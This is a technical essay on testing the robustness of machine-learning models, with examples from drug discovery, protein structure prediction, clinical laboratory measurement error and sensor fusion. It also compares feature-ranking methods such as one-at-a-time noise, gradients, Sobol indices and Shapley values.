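*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from earlier work and ties it to a safety requirement. If the model meets the requirement on the original image, it must also meet it on the changed one. One such requirement is that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is in front of it, in the same lane and within 10 metres. Braking and coasting both satisfy this requirement, so demanding identical outputs would be too strict. An expert lists the features that should make no difference, in this case the other vehicle's type and colour and the background, and arranges them in a tree from general to specific, for instance from "type" to "truck".

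The definition counts a model that always accelerates as robust, because the model fails the requirement on every original image and so the "if" condition is never met. Mozumder and colleagues avoid this loophole by starting only from images on which the model behaves correctly. Even so, changing only the colour of the vehicle ahead could produce a failure.

### Small changes that matter greatly

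Some small changes in a model's input should change its output a lot. A prescription for 0.5 mg becomes one for 5 mg if the zero and the decimal point disappear. Suppose a program that checks prescriptions divides each dose by 1,000 mg, so that its inputs run from 0 to 1. The tenfold overdose then changes the input by only 0.0045. If the developers have limited the model's Lipschitz constant to 6 to protect it against noise, its score can change by at most 0.027, and the program will almost certainly miss the error. If the program instead takes the base-10 logarithm of the dose, the same mistake changes the input by 1, and the limit no longer prevents a large change in the score.

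The matching rule is that a tenfold dose must raise the warning score by at least m. This rule can't apply to every drug, because doctors prescribe the steroid prednisolone, for example, at both 5 mg and 50 mg. Applying it therefore requires a pharmacist's list of the drugs for which a factor of ten is dangerous.

A model's design can prevent it from handling negation correctly. The notes "fever, no chest pain" and "no fever, chest pain" contain the same four words, so a model that only counts words must give both the same score, although the second patient may be having a heart attack. A language model takes word order into account and can distinguish the notes, but a tester still has to check that it does.

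Two genetic edits of the same size can have very different effects. In the gene for beta-globin, a part of haemoglobin, one three-letter stretch, GAG, codes for the amino acid glutamic acid. Changing the middle letter to T swaps in a different amino acid, and a person who inherits that variant from both parents has sickle-cell disease. Changing the last letter to A leaves the protein unchanged, because GAA also codes for glutamic acid. A tester who measures distance by counting altered letters would treat the two edits as equal.

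### Activity cliffs in drug discovery

Chemists have studied such cases most systematically. An activity cliff is a pair of molecules with nearly the same structure but very different potency against the same biological target. Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, built a benchmark called MoleculeACE from data on 30 targets. They counted two molecules as a cliff if their potency differed at least tenfold and they were more than 90% similar on at least one of three measures.

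All 24 methods the researchers tested struggled on cliff molecules. Methods that used chemists' hand-designed descriptions of molecules did better than deep networks that learned their own. A year later, the researchers found that a software bug had mislabelled some pairs, but their *Correction* (2023) reports the same conclusions. Cliffs are also fairly common in these data. In the corrected figures, 48% of the molecules tested against factor X, a blood-clotting protein, belong to at least one cliff.

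Newer models are more accurate, but the problem remains. Burns, Zalte and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors*, trained a network called CheMeleon to calculate standard chemical descriptions of a million molecules, then adapted it to each target. It was best, or statistically tied for best, on 29 of the 30 MoleculeACE datasets, but it was equally accurate on cliff molecules and ordinary ones in only four of those 29. Burns and colleagues found that CheMeleon represents similar molecules in nearly the same way, which makes them hard to tell apart later.

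Two studies from 2026 tried to correct this through training. In one, *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026) penalised networks for representing the two molecules in a cliff pair similarly. This made the representations less similar but hardly improved the predictions. With the best of these training methods, the typical error in predicted potency was still about 5.8-fold on cliff molecules, compared with about 4.8-fold on the whole test set under ordinary training.

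Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Molecular Similarity Works*, gave cliff molecules more weight in training. In predictions of how readily compounds dissolve in fat, the extra weight narrowed the gap between cliff and ordinary molecules by up to 30% and cut overall error by 9.7%, so focusing on cliffs need not reduce average accuracy. On a separate collection of molecules, they found errors at least 15% higher in the regions with the steepest cliffs, which is a real weakness but not a complete failure.

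An expert or a simple model can partly predict where cliffs will occur. In *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry*, Cuccarese (2026) analysed 25 million pairs of molecules and trained a model to rank the positions on a molecule where a small modification is most likely to matter. The model ranked a cliff-prone position first 53% of the time, compared with 27% for random ranking. Structure alone did not show which modification to make there, but the ranking is enough for a tester to decide where to look.

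*The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (2026) points out that whether a pair of molecules counts as a cliff depends on the measure of similarity. Many common descriptions of molecules ignore the arrangement of atoms in space, so two molecules that differ only in that arrangement can have identical descriptions. If their potencies differ, a model trained on those descriptions can't predict both correctly, however much training it gets.

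### Proteins with altered binding sites

Drug designers also use models that predict where a small molecule will sit on a protein. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested four of them, including AlphaFold3, with changes that ought to drive the molecule away. The tests started with the enzyme CDK2 and ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. Eleven of the enzyme's amino acids touch the ATP and hold it in place.

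The researchers replaced all eleven amino acids in three different ways. The first version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the contacts, but all four models still placed the ATP as before. The second used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that filled the pocket. Two models still left the ATP entirely inside the pocket, the other two moved it only partly, and in several predictions atoms overlapped, which is physically impossible. The third version replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity, and the models again left the ATP in its old pocket.

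A wider test of AlphaFold3 on 285 complexes gave a similar result. When the model had been right about the unaltered protein, it kept the same position after the alteration in more than half of the cases, whichever replacement the researchers used. Masters and colleagues suggest this happens because most of these models use related proteins, found through a search, as a guide. A few replacements don't change which proteins the search returns, so much of the model's input stays the same.

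These alterations are cruder than anything a drug designer is likely to meet, so they might exaggerate the practical problem. But studies of gentler or better-documented changes have found similar weaknesses. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predictions with the measured effects of single mutations and found limited accuracy in both AlphaFold3 and the newer Boltz-2, particularly for the mutations that deform a protein most. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) cites a study that found Boltz-2 better than older methods at picking out promising molecules but insensitive to mutations in the binding site.

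Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, replaced growing shares of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing disruptive substitutions. For single-chain proteins, AlphaFold3 on average still predicted the same overall shape after 40% had been replaced. Their most telling test used 15 proteins that switch shape in laboratory experiments when particular sites mutate, so the expected change was measured rather than assumed. AlphaFold3's predictions changed little when those sites were mutated. The predictions of ESMFold, a model that does not look up related proteins, changed much more in response to replacements in general, but it is unknown whether the new shapes are correct.

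### How training for invariance can hide real changes

No one intended the protein models to become unresponsive. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) and Tramèr and colleagues argue that developers can also cause this fault by training a model to keep its answer when the input changes. A common method is to choose a radius and train the model to give the same answer for every change smaller than that radius.

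Suppose a model has two inputs, heart rate and potassium, and the developer requires its answer to stay the same for any change within a set radius. A patient who gets out of bed may gain 15 beats a minute, which is harmless, but a rise of 2.5 units in potassium can be deadly. If the radius is 2, the harmless change lies outside it and can still flip the decision. If the radius is 20, the model has to give the same answer at a potassium of 4.5 and of 7. Any radius large enough to cover the harmless change also covers the deadly one.

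Setting separate tolerances for the two inputs, such as 20 beats and 0.2 units, solves the problem here. Images have no similarly simple solution, because a change to the same pixel can come from a harmless shift of the whole digit or from a stroke that turns a 3 into a 5.

Jacobsen and colleagues give an example with handwritten digits in which a program turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black before the image reaches the model. Most digit images are already nearly black and white, so small changes in brightness rarely affect the model's answer. But a stroke with a brightness of 0.45 vanishes, so a 4 whose extra strokes are that faint becomes identical to a 1, although a person can still read the 4.

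Trained networks can also miss changes that should alter the answer. When Tramèr and colleagues redrew digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with human readers on 33% of the digits that people now read differently. A network trained to withstand changes of that size agreed on none. The sample was small, since their automatic method changed the human reading of only 21 digits in 100. But across several defences and types of change, the hardened networks always did worse than the ordinary one.

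Normal test scores don't reveal this, because a standard dataset may contain crude patterns that predict the label and survive large perturbations. In this dataset, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8. A model that relies on this clue can score well but misclassify an unusually thin 8.

The trade-off comes from a poor choice of what counts as "near", not from invariance itself. Slight rotations and shifts leave a digit the same, and when Tramèr and colleagues added digits changed in these ways to the training data, the networks agreed with people more often. They still did worse than an ordinary network if they were also trained to keep their answers the same within a large radius. The experiments covered only simple digits, but the researchers expected the problem to appear with photographs once networks could withstand larger changes.

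### When the expert's rule is wrong

All of this depends on rules that people write, and those rules can be wrong. Terragni's group collected 191 such rules, called metamorphic relations, for language tasks and turned 36 of them into about 560,000 tests of three language models, including GPT-4. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The group checked 937 failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real errors. The rest were false alarms, in which a misspelling might have changed the meaning of the sentence, or both answers were acceptable. If 62% of all the failures were real, the true failure rate would be about 11%. The models are now old, but a better model would not remove these false alarms, because they come from the rules and from the automatic comparison of answers.

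Even laws of physics need care. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, tested networks that imitate simulations of flowing fluids. They accept a rule only if it meets four conditions:

- it has a basis in the physics or the software;
- the changed case satisfies the rule's assumptions;
- the boundaries and outputs of the two cases still correspond;
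- the tolerance is larger than the numerical error of the measurement itself.

Several plausible rules were unsuitable as strict tests. A mirrored channel should produce a mirrored flow, but the match between the two cases was only approximate, so the researchers kept the rule as a stress test and did not treat a violation as proof of an error. They postponed an absolute test of whether fluid is conserved because the reference simulations did not pass it cleanly either. They rejected another rule for fast airflow past a wing because it holds only for fluids that don't compress.

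Masters and colleagues checked their expectations with physical simulations, which supported most of them. When the researchers filled the pocket with phenylalanine, ATP spent none of the simulated time there. But with glycine, ATP stayed bound 42% of the time, compared with 61% in the natural enzyme, so a model that left ATP in place was less clearly wrong than the researchers had assumed.

In a test with glucose, the researchers attached small chemical groups to the sugar one at a time, expecting it to leave its pocket. One model, Chai-1, moved the sugar out after the first group, and they credited the model with reacting as expected. In the simulation, however, the sugar was still bound 81% of the time after the first group and 6% after the second. Judged by the simulation, Chai-1 was over-sensitive at the first step, and the models that hardly moved the sugar at that step were right.

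Reference data can also be wrong. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* describes a case in which one molecule's binding values for two proteins were swapped in ChEMBL, the source of MoleculeACE's data. A model that predicted both values correctly would have appeared wrong on both.

Experts also disagree with one another. Physicians, for example, disagree about how urgently a patient needs care. Testers can handle this by testing only where the experts agree. If three doctors consider potassium dangerous above 5.5, 6.0 and 6.5 respectively, all three will accept a rule that the score must be higher at 7 than at 4.5. That rule doesn't specify where between 5.5 and 6.5 the alarm should start, so the tester has no agreed answer for patients in that range.

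## Using measurement error to define a small change

A tester cannot apply a rule such as "a repeat potassium test must not change the decision" without knowing how far apart two potassium results normally are. Medical laboratories measure how much the results of each test vary when nothing is wrong. Using these measurements to define a small change is better than the simplest approach, which is to choose one size for every feature, such as 5% of its value.

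### Why one size misleads

*Physiological Rhythms and Biological Variation of Biomolecules* reports that a person's sodium level typically varies around its own average by 0.5%, and their adrenalin level by 135%. A 5% change is therefore ten times the normal variation for sodium but a small fraction of it for adrenalin. A tester who changes both by 5% may find prediction flips for sodium that would hardly ever happen in real patients, and miss the flips that adrenalin's much larger variation would cause.

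Another common method scales each change by the feature's standard deviation across patients, which is roughly how far a typical patient lies from the average. But the differences between patients are a poor guide to how much one patient's results vary. In figures that Campagner and colleagues give for emergency patients, the normal variation in one person's creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle, is only about 0.07 of the standard deviation across patients. This is because creatine kinase differs enormously from patient to patient. For calcium, the ratio is about 0.45. A perturbation of 0.1 standard deviations is therefore too large for creatine kinase and less than a quarter of the right size for calcium.

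### How laboratories set a size for each test

Laboratories distinguish three sources of variation in test results. Some arises before the analysis, for instance when a patient has not fasted or a sample is left too long. Analytical variation comes from the instrument, which gives slightly different results for the same blood. The rest is biological variation within the person.

They express the size of each as a coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of repeated results divided by their mean. If a person's potassium results average 4.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and have a standard deviation of 0.2, the CV is 5%. Analytical variation (CV_A) and within-person variation (CV_I) combine as follows:

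CV_total = √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

An analytical CV of 3% and a biological CV of 4% therefore give 5%, not 7%, because two independent errors often partly cancel.

Researchers separate instrument error from biological variation by sampling the same people repeatedly and measuring each sample more than once. For *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood* (2026), Sufrate-Vergara, Moreno-Parro and colleagues took blood weekly for 12 weeks from 26 healthy people and 18 dialysis patients in Madrid, and measured every sample twice. The difference between two measurements of the same sample can only come from the instrument, and most of the remaining week-to-week variation is biological. The last two rows of the table below are derived from their potassium results.

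| Potassium | Healthy people | Dialysis patients |
|---|---|---|
| Median level | 4.3 mmol/L | 4.8 mmol/L |
| Analytical CV | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Within-person CV | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Combined CV | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| One standard deviation | 0.23 mmol/L | 0.36 mmol/L |

Even a single feature may therefore need different sizes of small change for different patients. The amount of variation also differed so much between dialysis patients that Sufrate-Vergara and colleagues advise against using their average CV, which a second statistical method put at 9.6% instead of 6.8%. A tester should try more than one size for such a group.

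The right size also depends on what the tester wants to know. If the laboratory measures the same tube again, only analytical variation applies, and one standard deviation for a healthy person is about 0.15 mmol/L. If a nurse takes new blood a week later, biological variation applies too. Biological variation is a real change in the blood, so whether the model should ignore it depends on the model's purpose. A weekly swing in potassium is weak evidence of whether someone has chronic kidney disease, but an alarm for dangerous potassium levels should respond to a real rise, even an ordinary one.

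When a doctor compares two results, both contain errors, so the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times that of one result. Laboratories use this to calculate a reference change value, the smallest difference that chance is unlikely to explain. At the usual 95% level, it is 1.96 × √2 × CV_total, or about 15% for the healthy group. A healthy person's potassium would have to rise from 4.3 to above 4.9 before the change exceeded normal variation.

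Instruments can also read consistently high or low, an error that laboratories call bias. Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria (2024), in *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)*, give a common formula for the largest desirable bias, in which CV_G is the variation between different people's averages:

Desirable bias = 0.25 × √(CV_I² + CV_G²)

The listed limits range from 1.2% for total protein to 12% for ALT, a liver enzyme. For potassium in the healthy Madrid group, where CV_G was 3.1%, the formula gives about 1.3%, or 0.05 mmol/L. An error of that size is much smaller than the random variation, but it shifts every patient's result on that instrument in the same direction.

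### A worked example with potassium and lactate

In an invented example, a linear alarm model uses potassium and lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen. At one patient's usual levels, the log-odds are 0.3 below the alarm threshold. Each extra mmol/L of potassium adds 1.5 to the log-odds, and each extra mmol/L of lactate adds 0.4. The standard deviation of the error is 0.25 mmol/L for potassium, close to the figure for healthy people in Madrid, and 0.3 mmol/L for lactate.

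Potassium alone has to read 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2 mmol/L too high to set off the alarm. That is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 standard deviations. If errors follow the usual bell curve, a result is at least that much too high about 21% of the time. The same steps for lactate give a very different answer:

| | Potassium | Lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per mmol/L | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| One standard deviation of error | 0.25 mmol/L | 0.3 mmol/L |
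| Error needed to reach the threshold | 0.2 mmol/L | 0.75 mmol/L |
| The same in standard deviations | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Chance of a false alarm | about 21% | about 0.6% |

When both vary at once, their effects on the log-odds combine in the same way as the CVs:

√((1.5 × 0.25)² + (0.4 × 0.3)²) = √(0.375² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.39

The threshold is then 0.3 / 0.39 ≈ 0.76 standard deviations away, and the chance of a false alarm is about 22%. Lactate adds only one percentage point because its weight times its error is 0.12, compared with 0.375 for potassium. If the lactate error were 1.2 mmol/L, the product would be 0.48 and lactate would be the more fragile feature, even though its weight is less than a third of potassium's.

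This calculation assumes that the tester knows the patient's usual levels. If the 0.3 comes from a single earlier blood test, that test contains an error too, and the chance that the next one sets off the alarm is just under 30%. Instrument bias also affects the chance of an alarm. An instrument that reads potassium 0.05 mmol/L too high, which is within the desirable limit, raises it from the original 22% to about 28%.

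Laboratories already apply this reasoning to single tests, without a model. *Evaluation of the Biolabo Turbidimetric Assay for Automated Determination of Haemoglobin A1c* examines a test of long-term blood sugar and combines imprecision, bias and biological variation to estimate how often a doctor would misinterpret a result.

### Damaged blood samples

Some errors are much larger than normal variation. Red blood cells contain about 150 mmol/L of potassium, roughly 30 times the concentration in the fluid around them. If a needle or rough handling breaks the cells (haemolysis), some of that potassium leaks out. *A Reference chart for clinical biochemical tests of hemolyzed serum samples* (Ni, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports that 1% haemolysis adds 1.5 mmol/L to the potassium result, which would turn a normal 4.5 into an alarming 6.0.

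Suppose that damage adds 1.0 mmol/L to the invented patient's potassium result. The log-odds rise by 1.5, from 0.3 below the threshold to 1.2 above it, and the chance of a false alarm goes from 22% to about 99.9%. Testing the same tube again does not help because the extra potassium is still in it, so the patient needs a new blood sample.

Damaged samples matter even more for patients further from the threshold. If a patient's log-odds are 1.2 below it, ordinary error causes a false alarm only about 0.1% of the time, but a sample with the same damage causes one 78% of the time. If one sample in 100 were damaged this badly, damage would cause about seven times as many false alarms in such patients as ordinary error, so a test limited to ordinary error would miss most of these patients' false alarms.

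*Accuracy of Hemolyzed Potassium Levels in the Emergency Department* cites a study that found haemolysis in 32% of an emergency department's samples, though this includes slight damage that barely affects potassium. In serum, the clear fluid left after blood clots, haemolysis shows as a red tint that many analysers measure automatically. It is harder to detect in whole blood, which is already red, but *Improved potassium reliability in whole blood through hemolysis detection* describes a newer analyser that flags it. A tester therefore needs to know which samples' results the hospital's equipment would block before they reach the model.

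A realistic simulation of haemolysis can only raise potassium, whereas random noise can also lower it. Ni and colleagues treat the increase as independent of the patient's own level, so the tester should add a fixed amount in mmol/L rather than a percentage. In their experiments with blood from 20 people, broken red cells also raised several enzymes, including lactate dehydrogenase and AST. A tester who raises potassium but leaves these enzymes unchanged creates a combination that a damaged sample would not produce.

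The same error can also hide a dangerously low potassium. If a patient's true level is 2.8, an extra 1.0 raises the result to 3.8, which looks normal. *Pseudonormokalemia case report* points out that doctors find it harder to suspect a problem when a result is falsely normal. The error is also hard for the model to detect, since 3.8 is an ordinary potassium value.

### Two tests of diagnostic models

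Campagner and colleagues ran an early test of error-based perturbations in 2022. They used data from 1,422 emergency patients in Italy during the first months of the pandemic, 53% of whom had COVID-19. They trained seven common types of model to diagnose COVID-19 from 18 blood measurements, age and sex. Then they replaced the blood results of each patient in the test set with random values centred on the originals, with a spread based on each measurement's analytical and biological coefficients of variation (CVs).

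The best accuracy fell from 80% on the original results to 50% on the simulated ones. Even the type of model with the smallest drop in accuracy lost 25 percentage points. The best AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.69. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

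These losses are surprisingly large for blood tests that mostly vary by a few per cent. An accuracy of 50% is worse than answering "COVID-19" for everyone, which would be right 53% of the time. The simulation may have exaggerated the problem by varying each blood result independently, although the percentages of the five types of white blood cell must add up to 100. In patients without COVID-19, the share of the most common type would typically move by about 11 percentage points while the other four did not adjust, so some simulated patients could not exist. The data table also lists a within-person CV for AST of 52% in COVID-19 patients, compared with 9.5% in healthy people. None of the other 17 tests varied more in COVID-19 patients than in healthy people, so the 52% may have a misplaced decimal point.

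The researchers also tried two remedies. The first was training models on 100 randomly varied copies of each patient's data. With this method, a model built from decision trees lost only 0.6 percentage points and was still 79% accurate on the simulated results. The second was using algorithms that treat each patient's measurements as ranges of possible values instead of exact numbers. The best of these did equally well, and the worst lost 9 points.

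The remedies had an advantage they would not have in a hospital. The noise in training was generated in exactly the same way as the noise in the test, and its size depended on whether the patient really had COVID-19. For the cloud algorithms, the width of each test patient's cloud also depended on the true diagnosis, so the input contained information about the diagnosis the algorithms had to predict. The result for the varied copies is more convincing, because those models received only the blood values, but it shows protection against only one known kind of noise.

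In *Impact of analytical bias on machine learning models for sepsis prediction*, Yesil, Talli and colleagues (2025) found much less damage from bias, a different kind of error. They trained a model on white blood cells, platelets and the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a general sign of inflammation. They then applied 26 combinations of bias within the limits that laboratories accept, up to 7.7% for white cells, 6.7% for platelets and 31.6% for the sedimentation rate. The AUC fell from 90.6% to 87.8% at worst, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

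With only 211 people, the study could easily have missed a larger effect. The 95% confidence interval for the original AUC ran from 80.6% to 98.7%. The task was probably also easier than spotting sepsis on a ward, since the researchers compared outpatients with patients from wards for acute inflammation. The results also do not contradict those of Campagner and colleagues, who gave each patient different random errors. Yesil and colleagues shifted everyone's results by the same percentage, and AUC is a poor measure of the effects of such a shift.

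### How stable averages hide flipped decisions

AUC depends only on the order of the patients' scores. If a biased instrument raises everyone's log-odds by 0.1, the order stays the same and so does the AUC, but the decision flips for every patient who was less than 0.1 below the threshold. If that applies to 40 patients in 1,000, the flip rate is 4%. Real biases are less uniform, which is why the AUC in the sepsis study changed slightly, but the size of that change does not measure how many patients would have received a different result.

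Accuracy can also stay the same when outputs flip, because random errors in different patients offset each other. Suppose an alarm sounds falsely for 50 out of 1,000 patients on Monday and 50 on Tuesday, but only 30 patients have false alarms on both days. If nothing else changes, accuracy is the same on both days, even though the alarm's output changed for 40 patients.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured such flips directly, but by retraining the model instead of changing the patient's measurements. They trained each type of model 100 times and defined a patient's flip rate as the share of all pairs of trained models that disagreed about that patient. In one experiment, they drew a new sample of 500 simulated patients for each training run. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, averaged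 73.4% accuracy, and a neural network averaged 73.0%. But for patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the network's estimates typically spanned 49 percentage points across training runs, compared with 26 for logistic regression. With 5,000 training patients, the spans shrank to 15 points for the network and 8 for logistic regression.

Almost all flips occurred near the decision threshold of about 53%. In real data on deaths after heart attacks, the threshold was only 7%. The network's estimates were least stable for high-risk patients, but most of their estimates were so far above 7% that the classification did not change.

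Two other studies from 2026 found that models with similar overall performance can make very different predictions for the same patient. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) showed this for blood clots in deep veins, and *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk* showed it for deaths from COVID-19. Both studies compared models with each other, so they do not show how often measurement error would change a decision.

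Flip rates are comparable only if they are calculated the same way. In the potassium example, the alarm sounds on 22% of repeat tests. But if a tester compares pairs of repeat tests, as Miller and Blume did with pairs of models, the alarm sounds for only one of the two about 34% of the time (2 × 0.22 × 0.78).

### Simulating repeat tests

The potassium example needed only a short formula because the model was linear. Models that contain decision trees or ratios of measurements usually have no such formula. A tester can instead use Monte Carlo simulation, which means running the model many times, with new random errors added to the input each time, and counting how often the decision changes. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (Li and Plebani, 2026) suggests this method for nonlinear models in particular, but notes that laboratories have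 no single agreed way to calculate the uncertainty of such models.

Pescatore, Milliken and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical Validation of a Serum Biomarker Signature*, used it for a blood test for early pancreatic cancer. All of them work for Immunovia, the company that developed the test. The test combines five substances in the blood into one score, and a score on one side of a fixed cut-off counts as positive. The researchers first measured the precision of four of the substances by testing control samples four times a day for 20 days. A commercial instrument measures the fifth. Then they took the results of 738 earlier patient samples and proceeded as follows:

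1. For each sample, they shifted all five values up or down at random, in proportion to each substance's CV.
2. They recalculated the score and noted whether the result was still the same.
3. They repeated this 1,000 times per sample and recorded the share of unchanged results.

For 695 samples (94.1%), the result never changed in 1,000 runs of simulated errors. For 17 samples (2.3%), it stayed the same in less than 80% of runs. All the doubtful samples had scores close to the cut-off. If every sample kept its result in at least 50% of runs, an average run would have flipped fewer than 14 of the 738 results, or about 2%. A sample that never flipped could still do so, because 1,000 runs without a flip only suggest that the chance of one is below about 0.3%.

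Pescatore and colleagues checked some larger errors separately. Certain antibodies in a patient's blood can distort the measurement of cathepsin D, one of the five substances. When the researchers raised every sample's cathepsin D value by 28.8%, the largest distortion they had seen, nine results (1.2%) changed from negative to positive. Cathepsin D also breaks down at room temperature, and its measured level fell by 29% to 50% over 72 hours. The laboratory plans to reject samples that may have been at room temperature for more than six hours. The researchers did not calculate how many results would change if the laboratory tested such samples by mistake.

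The 94.1% accounts only for analytical error. The simulation left out within-person variation, which would also affect all five substances if a patient gave blood again a month later. The figure may also be slightly too high as a forecast of real repeat tests, because each measured value already contained one error before the simulation added another.

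## Ranking features by how easily they change the output

In the linear alarm model, potassium was more fragile than lactate because its weight times its typical error was larger. That simple calculation doesn't work for a model with 40 inputs, nonlinear responses and interactions between features, so testers need a procedure for ranking the inputs to decide which sensor to duplicate or which value to check first. The table lists six such procedures, roughly from weakest to strongest.

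| Method | What the tester supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | Test cases and a series of error sizes for each feature | The error size at which performance drops too far |
| Gradients | One case and access to the model's arithmetic | The slope of the score for each feature at that case |
| Variance-based indices | A range and a distribution for every feature | Each feature's share of the output's variation, alone and jointly |
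| Shapley values | One case and a baseline to compare it with | Each feature's contribution to the score |
| Search within feasible limits | Cases, permitted ranges and rules that link features | A possible change that flips the decision, if the search finds one |
| Formal verification | A region of permitted changes and a rule for the output | A proof that no change in the region breaks the rule, or an example that does |

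### Changing one feature at a time

*TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating diagnostic AI (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), describes the simplest procedure. The tester adds random noise to one feature, leaves the others unchanged, and raises the noise step by step, recalculating the model's performance each time. The tester then notes the highest noise level at which performance is still acceptable, for instance a drop of less than 5% in the F1 score. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of sick patients the model catches.

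Repeating this test for every feature ranks the features, provided the noise levels are multiples of each feature's own measurement error. A feature that exceeds the limit at half its normal error is fragile, and one that stays within it up to three times its normal error is probably safe. Testing 20 features at 10 noise levels takes 200 runs of the test set and requires no access to the model's internals. F1 can stay level while decisions flip in both directions, so it makes sense to record the flip rate at each noise level too.

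The bigger weakness is that features can be wrong at the same time. A hypothetical emergency brake has two inputs, a camera reading and a laser reading. Both range from 0 to 1 and rise with the evidence for an obstacle. The model takes the higher reading as its score, and the brake engages when the score passes 0.70. Fog can lower either reading to 0.40.

| Camera | Laser | Score | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
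| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | on |
| 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.88 | on |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | on |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | off |

One-at-a-time testing covers only the middle two rows. It shows a drop of 0.02 for the camera and none for the laser, so both inputs look harmless. In real fog, both readings fall and the brake stays off.

Testing every combination of features soon requires many tests, since 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Domain knowledge shortens the list by showing which features tend to change together. An engineer who knows that fog scatters light will change the camera and laser readings together, and a laboratory technician will change all the values that a damaged blood sample distorts.

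### Gradients

The gradient of the score at one case is a list of slopes, one for each input. For a neural network, software can compute all the slopes in a single backward pass through the layers, so the method is quick even for a heart trace with 60,000 numbers. Multiplying the size of each slope by the feature's typical error gives a number by which to rank the features.

The slopes describe only tiny changes around that case. In the brake example, the camera has a slope of 1 because its reading is higher, and the laser has a slope of 0, even though the brake fails only if both readings fall.

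Gradients are even less useful for models built from decision trees, because their scores are flat between cut-offs. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested a tree-based model that detects network intrusions. A method that estimates gradients changed none of 1,000 predictions, while one that switched categories and shifted numbers by up to 20% changed 89.2% of them. The flat scores probably explain the first result, which on its own would have made the model look perfectly stable.

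### Variance-based indices

Variance-based indices, or Sobol indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure how much of the output's variation comes from each input across its whole range. The tester gives every feature a distribution, draws thousands of random combinations and runs the model on each. With Y for the output and X_i for one feature, the first-order index is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

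The numerator of the first-order index is the variance that remains after averaging over all the other features. The total index also includes all of the feature's joint effects with other features. If a feature's total index is much larger than its first-order index, the feature matters mainly in combination with others.

Suppose fog affects each of the brake's two sensors half the time, independently of the other, and a clear sensor always reads 0.90. The score is then 0.90 unless both sensors are in fog, and its variance is 0.0469. The score averages 0.90 when the camera is clear and 0.65 when it is in fog. The variance of those two averages is 0.0156, so the camera's first-order index is 0.0156 / 0.0469, or one third. The laser's is the same. The remaining third of the variance comes from the joint effect that one-at-a-time testing missed. Adding that third to each sensor's first-order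 index gives a total index of two thirds.

Rare dangers add very little to these figures. If fog affects each sensor only 1% of the time, again independently, the joint failure adds about 0.000025 to the variance. Everyday fluctuation in the score with a standard deviation of 0.05 adds 0.0025, a hundred times as much. The standard indices also assume that features vary independently, but fog can affect the sensors together. Variance in the score does not directly measure changes in the decision, although a tester can reduce that problem by computing the indices for the yes-or-no decision instead.

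Ranking features this way takes a moderate amount of computation. A common scheme needs two more runs per sample than there are features, so 1,000 samples and 20 features take 22,000 runs.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the "winnings" are the difference between the model's score for a case and its score for a baseline. The calculation adds the features to the baseline one by one, notes how much each one changes the score when it joins, and averages over every possible order. For feature i among n features:

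φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

S runs over all groups of the other features, |S| is the size of the group, and f(S) is the score when only the features in S have their real values.

Two features can be added in only two orders. The baseline is the brake with both sensors in fog, which has a score of 0.40. Adding the camera first raises the score to 0.90, a gain of 0.50, while adding it after the laser raises the score from 0.88 to 0.90, a gain of 0.02. The camera's Shapley value is the average of these gains, 0.26. The laser's gains are 0.48 and 0, which average 0.24. The two Shapley values add up to 0.50, the full difference between 0.40 and 0.90.

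Shapley values credit both sensors, which gradients did not, but they cannot show which changes flip the decision. A second brake could start at 0.40 and add 0.26 when the camera is clear and 0.24 when the laser is clear. Its Shapley values would be identical to the first brake's. Yet if fog blocks only the camera, the second brake's score falls to 0.64 and it switches off, while the first brake stays on at 0.88.

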